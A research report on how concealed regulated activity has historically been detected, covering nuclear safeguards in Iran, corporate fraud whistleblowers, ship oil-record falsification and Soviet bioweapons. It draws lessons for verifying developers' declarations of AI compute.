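# How concealed regulated activity has been uncovered, how long it took, and what would catch underreported AI compute

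## What counts as concealment, and how to record who uncovered it

AI compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. It is one of the few inputs to AI that outsiders can count, because it consists of chips, buildings and electricity. Some governments now require reporting on it. If a developer or a state reported less compute than it had or used, what would reveal the gap, and how soon?

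AI has little history of concealment to draw on, but arms control, pollution control, fisheries and finance have much more. In all four fields, firms or states have hidden things they had to report or could not lawfully have, and others sometimes found out. The cases are comparable only if the records consistently show what the firm or state hid, who noticed and when.

This report measures compute in FLOP and H100-equivalents. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train an AI model. H100-equivalents measure a stock of chips by the number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre processor, that would have the same computing capacity. For example, 10,000 H100s, each working at 40% of a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A developer could therefore misstate the number of chips, the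 number of days or the total FLOP. Someone who knows two of these can check the third, but only as accurately as they know the percentage of peak speed the chips achieved.

### Three forms of concealment

A declaration is a report that a firm or state must make to a regulator or treaty body about a quantity, site or activity. It can mislead by giving a false figure for a declared activity, as when a developer reports a training run at a third of its real size. It can also omit part of a declared activity, as when a developer registers a data centre and reports every run there except one, or it can omit a site entirely.

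*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's task in much the same way. A verifier has to check that declared uses of compute are what the developer claims, that the use of known data centres is fully accounted for, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The verifier can detect a false figure by measuring what was declared, but can detect an omission only by comparing declared use with an independent total, such as a building's power consumption. Somebody has to find an undeclared site without being given its address.

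Iran's nuclear programme contains an example of each, all documented by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran gave a false figure in 1998, when it declared a quantity of depleted uranium as lost in processing. Five years later it admitted having used that uranium in unreported experiments, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The IAEA's June 2003 report of the same title describes the other two forms. Iran irradiated small amounts of undeclared uranium oxide in the Tehran Research Reactor, and it stored imported uranium at an undeclared laboratory.

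### Correctness and completeness

Inspectors assess a declaration for correctness, meaning whether what the state declared is true, and completeness, meaning whether it declared everything it had to. The IAEA's training material ties correctness to assurance that a state has not diverted declared nuclear material, and completeness to assurance that it has no undeclared material or activities. A declaration that contains a false figure is incorrect, and one that omits a site, or an activity at a declared site, is incomplete. When only the activity is omitted, inspectors already know the location.

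For decades, IAEA inspectors had good tools for checking that a state's nuclear declarations were correct, but poor ones for checking that they were complete. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and the IAEA verifies the accounts. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker 2023) describes how inspectors measure material on site, check the layout of plants and keep them under surveillance. To find a secret plant, they rely on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies and on their own limited information. Baker concludes that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared facilities (Iraq before 1991 is the best-known failure, and Syria a later one), though the weapons programmes were abandoned or discovered by others before they produced a weapon.

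The gap was more practical than legal. In the early 1990s the IAEA's board concluded that existing agreements already gave the agency the right and obligation to verify completeness, but inspectors still needed information and access. According to the IAEA, a reform effort called Programme 93+2 aimed to let safeguards address completeness as well as correctness. It ended in May 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol. Participating states report on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment and let inspectors visit places to check for undeclared activity. The IAEA's *Strengthening measures* explains that inspectors can also take environmental samples beyond the declared locations. The protocol came 25 years after the first comprehensive agreements, based on the dates in the IAEA (2022) glossary.

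It is also optional, and accepting it does not quickly lead the IAEA to conclude that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Of 182 states with comprehensive agreements in 2024, 137 had the protocol in force, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA reached that conclusion for only 75 of the 137. For 61 others with the protocol, and 31 states without it, the agency could conclude only that declared material remained in peaceful use.

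The same asymmetry would apply to verifying AI compute by reading meters and logs in registered data centres. A long run of clean inspections would be good evidence about those data centres but almost no evidence about whether an unregistered one existed.

### Who noticed, and with what

A detection channel is the kind of person or evidence that first revealed a concealed activity. Accounts of past cases tend to draw on six:

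- insiders, who know of the activity through work in or for the organisation that hides it;
- defectors, who are insiders of a state programme and leave for another country, where they tell what they know;
- physical traces, such as particles, emissions, or construction that a satellite can photograph;
- statistical inconsistencies, where reported numbers do not fit each other or an outside total;
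- outside researchers, including academics, journalists and campaign groups;
- regime collapse, which opens archives and frees officials to talk.

The list mixes people (insiders, defectors and outside researchers) with evidence (physical traces and statistical inconsistencies), and it also includes regime collapse, an event that releases both. An academic who spots a hidden plant on a satellite image therefore belongs under both outside researchers and physical traces, and a bookkeeper who sees that her employer's accounts do not balance belongs under both insiders and statistical inconsistencies. Two people could code the same fifty cases, agree on every fact, and still rank the channels differently. The list also omits inspectors and intelligence services, which detect much of the concealment in arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, writing about AI, treat national intelligence as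 a separate layer from whistleblowers and staff interviews.

Two columns solve most of this, one for the person and one for the evidence. The coding sheet then needs four dates.

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Form of concealment | False figure, omitted part or undeclared site |
| Who noticed | Insider, defector, inspector or regulator, intelligence service, outside researcher, successor government, or unknown |
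| What evidence they had | Testimony, documents, physical trace, statistical inconsistency, purchase or trade records, or unknown |
| Start | When the concealment began, and who supplied that date |
| First sign | The earliest date on which someone outside the concealing group held specific evidence |
| Exposure | When specific, credible evidence became public or reached the responsible authority, whichever came first |
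| Confirmation | The date of an official finding, a conviction or an admission |

Regime collapse does not need its own value, because a successor government that opens the files goes in the column for who noticed, and the files go in the column for evidence.

The detection lag is the time from start to exposure. From many lags, one can estimate a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a still-hidden activity is exposed. The detection rate is the share of all concealed cases that are ever exposed. It is harder to estimate because a coding sheet cannot include cases that were never exposed. The interval between first sign and exposure also matters, because somebody other than the authority already knew during that time.

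### A disputed case: Natanz and Arak

On 14 August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran (NCRI), an exile opposition group, named two secret nuclear sites at a press conference in Washington. According to Al Bawaba's *Opposition group* (2002), a news report from the next day, the NCRI cited sources inside the Iranian government. It described a nuclear fuel production plant and research laboratory at Natanz and a plant at Arak for heavy water, which lets some reactors run on natural uranium. Natanz was in fact a site for enriching uranium in gas centrifuges, which can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb.

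The National Council of Resistance of Iran's *Information on Two Top Secret Nuclear Sites of the Iranian Regime* (2002) claimed that the two projects had been secret until the group's press conference. Others agreed, including the Carnegie Endowment (2004), which credited the group with "blowing the whistle" on both sites. Coded this way, Natanz counts as a success for insiders who talked to an exile group.

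In *NCRI Did Not Discover Natanz* (2006), a post on his blog Arms Control Wonk, the nuclear proliferation scholar Jeffrey Lewis argues that this is wrong. His case rests mainly on an article that the reporter Mark Hibbs published in a trade newsletter on 23 December 2002. Western officials told Hibbs that American analysts had spent about a year firming up a suspicion that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy water plant at Arak. The analysts used high-resolution satellite imagery and information on what Iran was buying. About six months before the article, around June 2002, the United States gave the IAEA the coordinates of the sites, and a few of the agency's staff began to study the sites on commercial satellite photographs. According to Lewis, someone then leaked the material to the exiles, who got the purpose of Natanz wrong because their information was second-hand.

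Several officials have backed the claim of prior knowledge. In *Iraq and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a speech he gave as CIA director, Tenet (2004) called it "flat wrong" to say that the Iranian opposition's reports had surprised his agency. He added that American spies had penetrated the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Lewis also cites a 2005 *Newsweek* article in which current and former officials said that American policymakers had already received all the group's major revelations in classified form from other sources. But Lewis (2007), in *NCRI Still Didn't Discover Natanz*, quotes John Negroponte, a former director of national intelligence, who credited sources inside Iran opposed to the regime. Lewis replies that Negroponte did not hold that post in 2002.

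None of this is conclusive. Hibbs wrote four months after the press conference and named no sources, and American officials had an interest in not looking surprised. In February 2004 Tenet spoke of reports "last year", which taken literally means 2003, and the exile group made further claims after August 2002, so he may have meant those. The mistake about Natanz doesn't prove much either, since a clerk or builder there could have misunderstood the site's purpose.

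The date of the American briefing is also in doubt. ElBaradei (2003), in *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors (Excerpts)*, told his board that the information had come to the IAEA's knowledge "last September", which does not fit a briefing in June. But according to Lewis, ElBaradei had confirmed the six-month figure to the Associated Press in December 2002. The agency may have heard informally in the middle of the year and dated its official knowledge from September, when ElBaradei asked Iran's vice president about the press reports. Lewis expects certainty only when governments declassify the files.

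The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), a research group in Washington, also has a claim. After the exiles had spoken, it bought commercial satellite images of both places, and on 12 December 2002 it published its conclusion that Natanz might hold an enrichment plant. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA to Visit Two 'Secret' Nuclear Sites in Iran*, ISIS based its view of Arak on the images alone but its view of Natanz on the images and "other sources". Lewis credits Corey Hinderstein of ISIS with being the first to publicly identify Natanz as a centrifuge plant.

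Inspectors came last, when ElBaradei arrived on 21 February 2003, a little over six months after the press conference. The IAEA had first planned a visit for October 2002, but Iran, which had no obligation to allow one, later asked for a delay from December to February. When ElBaradei came, Iran declared two enrichment plants at Natanz for the first time and let him see both. The smaller, a pilot plant, already held over 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings, and the larger was to hold more than 50,000 centrifuges. Iran confirmed that it was building the heavy water plant at Arak, but ElBaradei did not make his expected visit there on that trip, according to Dawn's *Iran refuses to allow nuclear inspections*.

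There are therefore three ways to fill in the sheet for Natanz. In all three columns, concealment starts when construction began, which the IAEA puts in 2001 without giving a month.

| | Credit to the exile group | Credit to US intelligence | Credit to ISIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Insiders, through exiles | Intelligence service | Outside researchers |
| Evidence | Testimony | Satellite images, purchase records | Satellite images, "other sources" |
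| First sign | Unknown, before 14 August 2002 | About December 2001 | 14 August 2002 |
| Exposure | 14 August 2002 | About June 2002 | 12 December 2002 |
| Confirmation | 21–22 February 2003 | 21–22 February 2003 | 21–22 February 2003 |
| Detection lag | 7 to 20 months | 6 to 18 months | 11 to 23 months |

Whom we credit changes the channel completely but the lag by only a few months. The channel matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for a whistleblower office or for satellite images and purchase data, and here it depends on a disputed newsletter article. The middle column seems the most likely to be right, because Hibbs's account is specific, appeared within months of the events, and is at least compatible with what later officials said. A careful coder would enter it as probable and keep 14 August 2002 as the latest possible date of exposure. For Arak, the start date should stay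 blank, because the IAEA's June 2003 report mentions only that the plant was under construction.

Natanz may not have been a false declaration. Until 26 February 2003, Iran's arrangements with the IAEA required design information on a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material entered it. Iran put uranium gas into the first centrifuge at the pilot plant on 25 June 2003, so under that rule the information was due by 27 December 2002, four months after the press conference. The agreement did not require Iran to declare a heavy water plant at any stage. Iran had kept both sites secret, but it had not missed a deadline for either when the exiles named them in August 2002.

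The breach that the IAEA did find in June 2003 was Iran's failure to report importing 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds in 1991. Inspectors uncovered it by repeatedly asking the supplier state about the transfer until it confirmed the shipment, and Iran then acknowledged it. The evidence was the supplier's confirmation of a shipment missing from Iran's accounts, and the lag was 11 to 12 years. Using one row per site or activity is safer than one row per country, because a single entry for "Iran, 2002" would merge this case with Natanz and omit a detection channel that worked.

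### Errors in coding, and how they show

The most common mistake is to credit the last source in the chain, usually whoever held the press conference. The authority's behaviour tends to reveal this mistake. If inspectors were already studying photographs of a site before the public heard of it, as Hibbs reported of the IAEA, then someone had told them earlier. A public account that gives the right location but the wrong purpose also suggests an earlier source, though this is weak evidence on its own. To avoid the mistake, the record should list every source with its date, credit the earliest one that held specific evidence, and mark the later ones as relays. A relay can still matter a great deal. The public debate about Natanz began with the exiles, and ElBaradei raised press reports with Iran's vice president in September 2002.

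A public tip may also pass on intelligence from a government that does not want to be identified as the source. The Christian Science Monitor's *Imminent Iran nuclear threat?* reports a wide belief that Israeli intelligence gave the exile group the evidence on Natanz and Arak, and Lewis suspects a leak of American findings. Neither account names a source for the transfer, so coders should not record either as fact, nor should they record as fact the group's own claim to have sources inside the Iranian government. Coders have grounds to suspect a hidden government source when the tipster has no visible means of access or the information is of a kind that satellites or intercepts produce, particularly if a government wanted the matter public and had a reason to hide how it knew. In such cases, they should enter "unknown" for who noticed. If they write "insider" instead, a collection of cases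 will overstate how often insiders come forward and understate what intelligence services contribute.

The start date does the most damage to the lag. In February 2003 Iran told inspectors that its centrifuge work had begun in 1997 and had relied on open literature and computer simulation. Agency experts who visited in June judged that nobody could have reached the level seen at Natanz without testing machines on uranium gas. Confronted with this in August, as the IAEA's second report of 2003 on safeguards in Iran recounts, officials moved the decision to launch the programme back to 1985. By November 2004 the IAEA had a fuller chronology, much of it on Iran's own word. Measured to August 2002, the possible lags for the enrichment programme are these:

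| Event taken as the start | Year | Lag to August 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Search of technical literature begins | 1985 | About 17 years |
| Centrifuge drawings arrive from a clandestine supply network | 1987 | About 15 years |
| Start date that Iran first gave | 1997 | About 5 years |
| Uranium gas first fed into a centrifuge | 1999 | About 3 years |
| Construction begins at Natanz | 2001 | About 1 year |

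A start date that rests on an admission typically falls on a round or convenient date and moves earlier when new evidence arrives. It also biases comparisons between cases, because the harder investigators press, the earlier the start they uncover, so a thoroughly investigated case appears to have stayed hidden longer than a neglected one. An admission establishes only the minimum length of the concealment, since the concealer may have more to admit.

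Each row should start on the date when that activity was first hidden from someone entitled to know about it. For Iran's enrichment work, 1985 is too early, because reading technical literature broke no rules. 1999 is a better date, because nuclear material was then in use at an undeclared workshop. For Natanz itself, the start is 2001 if the criterion is secrecy. If the criterion is a missed deadline, concealment had not begun when the exiles revealed the site, and Natanz should not be counted as a false declaration.

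## Employees and other insiders in firms

A firm that conceals something from a regulator can rarely conceal it from all its employees, because some of them run the equipment, pay the suppliers and write the false reports. These employees already have evidence that an inspector or a journalist would have to search for, yet most of them never come forward. Insiders expose something only if they understand what it is, have somewhere to report it, and have a reason to accept the consequences of reporting.

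An employee with access to a firm's records may still not recognise a false declaration, because that requires knowing both the true figure and the declared one, and in a large firm different people often hold the two. A ship's engineer who pumps waste overboard and then sees the logbook knows both, but a technician who installs 20,000 chips may never learn what the employer told the regulator about them. Employees also need a suitable place to report. A supervisor or an internal hotline is useful against a dishonest colleague but much less so when the firm's managers ordered the concealment. The motive for reporting despite the personal risk can be conscience, fear of prosecution, a grudge or money.

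### Who first revealed fraud in large US firms

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examines who first exposed fraud in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Its starting point was 2,171 class actions in which shareholders claimed that a firm had misled them. Law firms file these suits almost automatically after a share price falls sharply, so the list should contain nearly every important fraud that became public. Dyck, Morse and Zingales kept US firms with at least $750 million in assets, dropped suits that courts dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million, and removed a few other groups, which left 216 cases. Strictly speaking, these are all allegations, because firms settle such suits before a verdict and almost never admit wrongdoing.

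For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to identify who started its exposure. A law student and at least one author coded every case separately, and a year later the authors recoded them all without consulting the earlier answers. The result often differs from the popular account. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, they credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the exposure. Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower, supplied inside information when the scandal was already emerging. To check their dates, the researchers looked at share prices, which fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the event they had picked.

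Short sellers profit when a share price falls, so they have a motive to spread bad news, but they also have a motive to stay anonymous. The study therefore credited a short seller whenever bets against the firm in the three months before exposure were more than three standard deviations above the level of the year before. This raised the number of cases credited to short sellers from 5 to 22. In 64 of the 216 cases, the firm's own board or management revealed the fraud, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The remaining 152 cases divide as follows.

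| Who revealed the fraud | Cases | Share | Share weighted by settlements and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short seller | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analyst | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Industry regulator or other agency | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Auditor | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
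| Client or competitor | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| Shareholder | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firm | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

The 2007 working paper by Dyck and colleagues gave different shares: 19% for employees, 16% for industry regulators, 14% each for the media and auditors, and 6% for the SEC. Employees have the largest share in both versions, but only by a small margin.

The 17% figure for employees is probably too low. The researchers credited the media whenever a story named no source, and they acknowledge that an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the people they credited. If employees were the source in all 20 media cases, their share would be 30%. Outside auditors also count as insiders, since they work for the firm. Employees and auditors together account for 42 of the 152 cases, or 28%, and they were the only two groups who got most of their information from inside the firm. However,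 employees exposed only 12% of the full 216 cases, even though the firms in the sample had thousands of staff between them who could have spoken.

Access to inside information helped, but less for the biggest frauds. Detectors with such access were 15 percentage points more likely to reveal the fraud, but when Dyck and colleagues weighted the cases by size, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. They explain that outsiders find it worthwhile to investigate when the stakes are high enough. The results for journalists fit this explanation well, since their share of detections nearly doubles when cases are weighted by size.

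### What speaking up cost, and what money changed

In 82% of the cases in which employees gave their names, the employee lost the job, resigned under pressure or ended up with significantly altered duties. Many also reported moving to another industry, and often to another town, to escape harassment. The lawyer for James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, predicted that Bingham would never work in corporate America again. George Galatis, an engineer at the power company Northeast Utilities, said of his decision to come forward, "If I had it to do over again, I wouldn't". The manuscript of the article puts the share of employee whistleblowers who stayed anonymous at 45% in its introduction and at 37% in its detailed section, which counts 27 cases.

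The figures cover only people who thought speaking up was worthwhile. Those who expected worse consequences presumably kept quiet, so the figures understate the harm the average employee would face.

Auditors who revealed a client's fraud also tended to lose business. Half lost that client within the year or shortly after, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud was revealed by another outsider. The study detected no compensating gain in new clients.

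Avoiding legal liability seems to have been one reason employees spoke up in 35% of the cases with a named employee. Weston Smith, a vice president at the hospital company HealthSouth, spoke up but still received a 27-month sentence. In 29% of the cases, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, but the evidence did not show whether the firm had dismissed the employee for complaining internally or the employee had gone public in revenge for a dismissal.

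Another 29% involved a reward suit. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who reveals a fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Three such suits in the sample had settled, paying the whistleblowers $35 million, $35 million and $70 million after waits of up to ten years. Whistleblowers found it hard to earn anything outside this law. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried betting against its shares until he realised that this broke insider-trading rules. He then took his information to a short seller, who did not pay him, and a newspaper, which refused to. The government would not hire him as a consultant, but a lawyer for shareholders gave him a small contract.

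Dyck and colleagues tested whether rewards bring people forward by comparing healthcare with all other industries. The government pays many healthcare bills, so people who report fraud there can often sue for a reward. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those in other industries. The gap remained after controlling for whether the industry was regulated and how many layers of management its firms typically had. Rewards did not seem to attract baseless claims, since the proportion of frivolous suits was lower in healthcare than elsewhere.

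This is good evidence that financial rewards matter, but it has two weaknesses. The totals imply that only about 20 of the frauds were in healthcare, so a few different outcomes would change the 41% considerably. The 41% is also a share of exposed frauds, not of all frauds, so it can't show whether rewards led employees to reveal frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden or only to report them before a journalist or an auditor did.

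Legal protection did less. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, passed after Enron, required listed companies to set up a confidential route for employee complaints and strengthened protection against dismissal. According to the September 2009 draft by Dyck and colleagues, the employees' share then fell from 18% to 13%. Part of the fall reflects a rise in the auditors' share from 6% to 24%, since the shares must add up to 100%, but there is no sign of the increase that the law's supporters wanted. Dyck and colleagues suggest that job protection does little for an employee who is ostracised at work, and nothing if the firm goes bankrupt.

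The auditors' rise is more encouraging. New standards gave them greater responsibility for finding fraud, and the power to hire and fire them passed from managers to independent directors. The scandals had also just destroyed Arthur Andersen, one of the largest audit firms, which probably made the others more careful. All this happened within a couple of years, so nobody can tell which change caused the rise. But an insider who has a duty to report, and whom the suspected managers cannot dismiss, is in a much better position to do so than an employee who has only been promised protection.

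### Fraud against the employer

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body of investigators, has a much larger and more recent collection of cases. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) analyses 2,402 cases that members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43% of them, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of all the cases. The typical fraud had lasted 12 months when it was discovered.

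Almost all of these frauds were committed against the employer rather than by it. ACFE defines occupational fraud as misusing an employer's resources to enrich oneself, and 90% of the cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets. An employee who reports a colleague for inventing invoices helps the firm and can expect some support from its managers, but one who reports the firm's own false declaration can't expect that support. The 43% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often tips would reveal concealment ordered by managers.

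Tips were common, but they were not especially quick.

| How the fraud came to light | Median duration |
|---|---|
| Notification by law enforcement | 24 months |
| External audit | 18 months |
| Confession | 14 months |
| Tip, internal audit, management review, document examination, or accident | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 7 months |
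| Surveillance or monitoring | 6 months |

The methods that found fraud fastest check records or activity continuously, without waiting for anyone to come forward. This comparison may overstate their advantage, since routine checks tend to catch crude schemes that would not have lasted long anyway.

Frauds that more closely resembled a false declaration lasted longer. Financial statement fraud, in which someone misstates the organisation's accounts, made up only 6% of the cases but lasted a median of 24 months. Frauds by owners or executives lasted 23 months, compared with 14 for managers and 8 for ordinary employees. People at the top can override checks and decide who sees which records, and employees who notice a fraud have to report it to someone above them. Yet 32% of the whistleblowers who did not use a formal channel went first to their direct supervisor.

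Organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel found fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Organisations that set up hotlines probably also have better accounting controls, so the hotlines may not account for the whole six-month difference.

In the September 2009 draft, Dyck and colleagues reported that frauds by firms lasted a median of 1.4 years when employees revealed them, compared with 1.2 years for all outside detection, which included employees because they were considered external to the firm's governance. They measured from the start date alleged in the shareholders' suit and capped every case at three years, so the true lags are likely to be longer, particularly for the most successful concealments.

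### Falsified oil records at sea

In shipping, US law provides all three conditions that an insider needs. Oily water collects at the bottom of a ship's engine room. Under MARPOL, the international convention on pollution from ships, a crew may generally discharge this water only after treatment has reduced the oil to 15 parts per million, and an engineer must enter each operation in an oil record book. Treatment and disposal ashore take time and money. Some crews instead fit a bypass, known as a "magic pipe", pump untreated water overboard and make false entries in the book.

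The United States generally cannot prosecute a foreign ship for what it discharged on the high seas, but under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships it can prosecute the operator when the crew presents a false record book to the Coast Guard in an American port. The act also lets the court give up to half of the fine to whoever supplied the information that led to the conviction, and a share of a large fine can exceed many years of a seafarer's wages. Coast Guard officers come aboard and question the crew, and those who handle a pipe that bypasses the treatment equipment know what it does. An engineer with photographs of the pipe can prove almost unaided that the record book is false, because the crew recorded in it that the water went through the equipment.

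The best-known case involved the cruise ship *Caribbean Princess*. According to the US Department of Justice, a newly hired engineer found in August 2013 that colleagues had used a bypass pipe, known as a magic pipe, to discharge oily waste off the English coast. He reported it to the British maritime authorities and left the ship at Southampton. Senior engineers had the pipe removed and told the crew to lie. The British authorities gave the US Coast Guard evidence that included photographs taken before and after the pipe was removed, and American officers examined the ship in New York that September. The department announced in December 2016 that the operator, Princess Cruise Lines, had agreed to plead guilty to seven felony charges and pay $40 million.

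The investigation found that the ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005, a year after it entered service, so detection took about eight years. In 2017 the judge awarded the engineer $1 million, 2.5% of the total penalty. That is a lot of money for an engineer, but it came almost four years after his report, and he had no guarantee of getting any of it.

Engine crews must have changed many times in those eight years, and the reward was available throughout. The engineer who spoke had just arrived, so he had presumably signed no false entries and had no years of silence to explain. Several of the whistleblowers in the corporate sample were also newcomers. In the September 2009 draft, Dyck and colleagues record that accounting staff at the conglomerate Cendant revealed a fraud while integrating a newly acquired firm. At the telecommunications company ICG, a new chief executive forced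 the disclosure and left within months. A few cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that when a firm recruits, merges or changes managers, concealed activity is more likely to be exposed than the number of people who know about it would indicate.

### Does a secret fail faster as more people know it?

David Robert Grimes, a physicist, tried to answer this with a formula in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that the enormous conspiracies some people believe in, such as a faked Moon landing, could not have stayed secret. For a group of constant size, the probability that the secret has failed within *t* years is

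L(t) = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here *N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that each of them reveals it in a given year, intentionally or accidentally. The chance that one person stays silent for a year is 1 − p, so the chance that all of them do is (1 − p)^N. The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one person reveals the secret that year, which Grimes uses as a constant hazard rate.

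He estimated *p* from three secrets that came out, using the value at which the formula gives a 50% chance of failure by the time each was exposed. The US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme PRISM, with 30,000 people over about 6 years, gives 4.09 × 10⁻⁶. The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.20 × 10⁻⁶, with 6,700 people over 25 years. Misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory, with 500 people over 6 years, gives 2.45 × 10⁻⁴, about 60 times the PRISM value.

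If 10,000 people know a secret and *p* has the PRISM value, the expression in brackets comes to 0.040, and the probability of exposure over five years is 1 − e^(−0.20), or 18%. If only 100 people know it, the probability is 0.2%. The FBI value of *p* gives very different probabilities.

| People who know | Exposed within 5 years, PRISM value | Exposed within 5 years, FBI value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
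| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |

Group size matters in both columns, but the choice of *p* matters nearly as much. A hundred people could keep the secret almost indefinitely under the PRISM value, but would have a one in nine chance of losing it within five years under the FBI value. The two values differ partly because of how Grimes counted the people who knew. His 30,000 for PRISM is roughly the whole staff of the agency, most of whom may have known nothing about the programme. If only 500 of them had understood it, the PRISM value would equal the FBI value, since both secrets lasted about 6 years.

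A more serious objection is that Grimes used only secrets that were exposed, which biases his estimate of *p* upward. If, for each of the three, nine others just as large and as old had stayed secret, the right value of *p* would be about a tenth of his. This is plausible, given one estimate that only about a third of corporate frauds are ever detected.

The two errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows the size of either. The formula also treats people as equally likely to talk and as deciding independently, but a reward, a dismissal or a colleague's confession can change many minds at once. It cannot supply a detection lag for AI compute or anything else. Its modest use is to show that a small yearly risk of exposure is close to *N* × *p*, so halving the number of people who understand the secret roughly halves that risk.

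### Where the channel fails

Compartments are meant to give each employee only the part of the work that he or she needs. A firm can therefore employ thousands of people on a concealed project and have only a few dozen who could recognise it as concealment. Consistent with this, Dyck and colleagues found that employees were less likely to be the ones who revealed fraud in industries with more layers of management, though they measured hierarchy by industry and not within each firm. Compartments are hard to maintain when somebody eventually has to combine the records, as the accountants at Cendant did with two sets of books.

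Restricting knowledge to a few employees also makes retaliation easier, because managers can work out who wrote an anonymous letter more easily if twelve people knew than if 5,000 did. The employees with the best evidence are therefore the easiest to identify, and a regulator's promise to keep their names secret may not reassure them. Rewards address this problem more directly than confidentiality does, because they compensate whistleblowers for the careers they expect to lose. The reward must be large enough to do so, which is difficult where a false declaration carries only a small fine. The same would be true for whistleblowers at AI companies.

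Even when an insider accepts the risks of reporting, the report may lead nowhere. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, protested internally about the Tuskegee study in 1966 and again in 1968. The agency was running the study itself. Officials considered his objections and decided to continue, and the study ended in 1972, after the Associated Press published the story. Reporting to a separate authority does not guarantee action either. Mark Parker, a branch manager at the medical supplier Apria Healthcare, brought a reward suit over his employer's conduct, but the government did not join it.

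Ignored reports also distort the record by making the detection lag look short. Under the definition of exposure, a case counts as uncovered once a regulator receives specific, credible evidence, even if the regulator files it away and the concealment continues for years. A coder should therefore also note the date on which the authority first acted on the report. For the *Caribbean Princess*, the report and the first action were only weeks apart, but confirmation, through the operator's plea, took more than three years.

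## Defectors from state programmes and archives opened after regimes fell

Insiders of secret state programmes seldom have anyone at home to tell, because the authorities that would receive the report belong to the state that is hiding the activity. Employees who report a dishonest firm may lose their careers, but they can take the evidence to a regulator or a court. Even a senior official may fail to stop a secret state programme, and a technician is unlikely to do better. Boris Yeltsin, later Russia's president, ran the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region when a military plant there released anthrax in 1979. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) quotes an interview in which he claimed to have taken the matter to the head of the KGB, who ordered the production facilities scrapped. The military moved the laboratories to another region and continued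 the work.

The penalties are also worse. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) reports that under Russian law people can still go to prison for revealing details of classified programmes from before 1992. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Many insiders can report only by leaving the country, but a closed state decides who may travel. It tends to trust senior people to do so, and they speak late, if at all, because they have spent years helping to hide the activity and have much to lose by revealing it.

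The National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* describes human sources as the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons. It discusses a proposal called societal verification, in which states would pass laws that forbid people to take part in treaty violations, require them to report violations to an international body, and give immunity to those who do. Such laws would help most in countries whose governments obey their own laws. They might also deter other governments slightly, since no government can be certain that everyone it recruits will stay loyal.

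### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928, but in the early 1970s the work grew much larger and became illegal. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, followed in April 1972. The Soviet Union signed it at once and declared in 1975, when the convention came into force, that it had none. The convention has no inspectors. American and Soviet negotiators had deleted the verification provisions from the British draft, according to slides from CISSM (2013), a centre for security studies at the University of Maryland.

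*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand the programme to between 1969 and 1971 and gives much of the credit to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo. Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, in which Soviet science had fallen behind, and apparently got it by arguing that the Americans would use the technique for weapons. A secret edict of 1971 created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. Its scientists tried to make plague resistant to antibiotics, among other things, while the defence ministry ran its own institutes.

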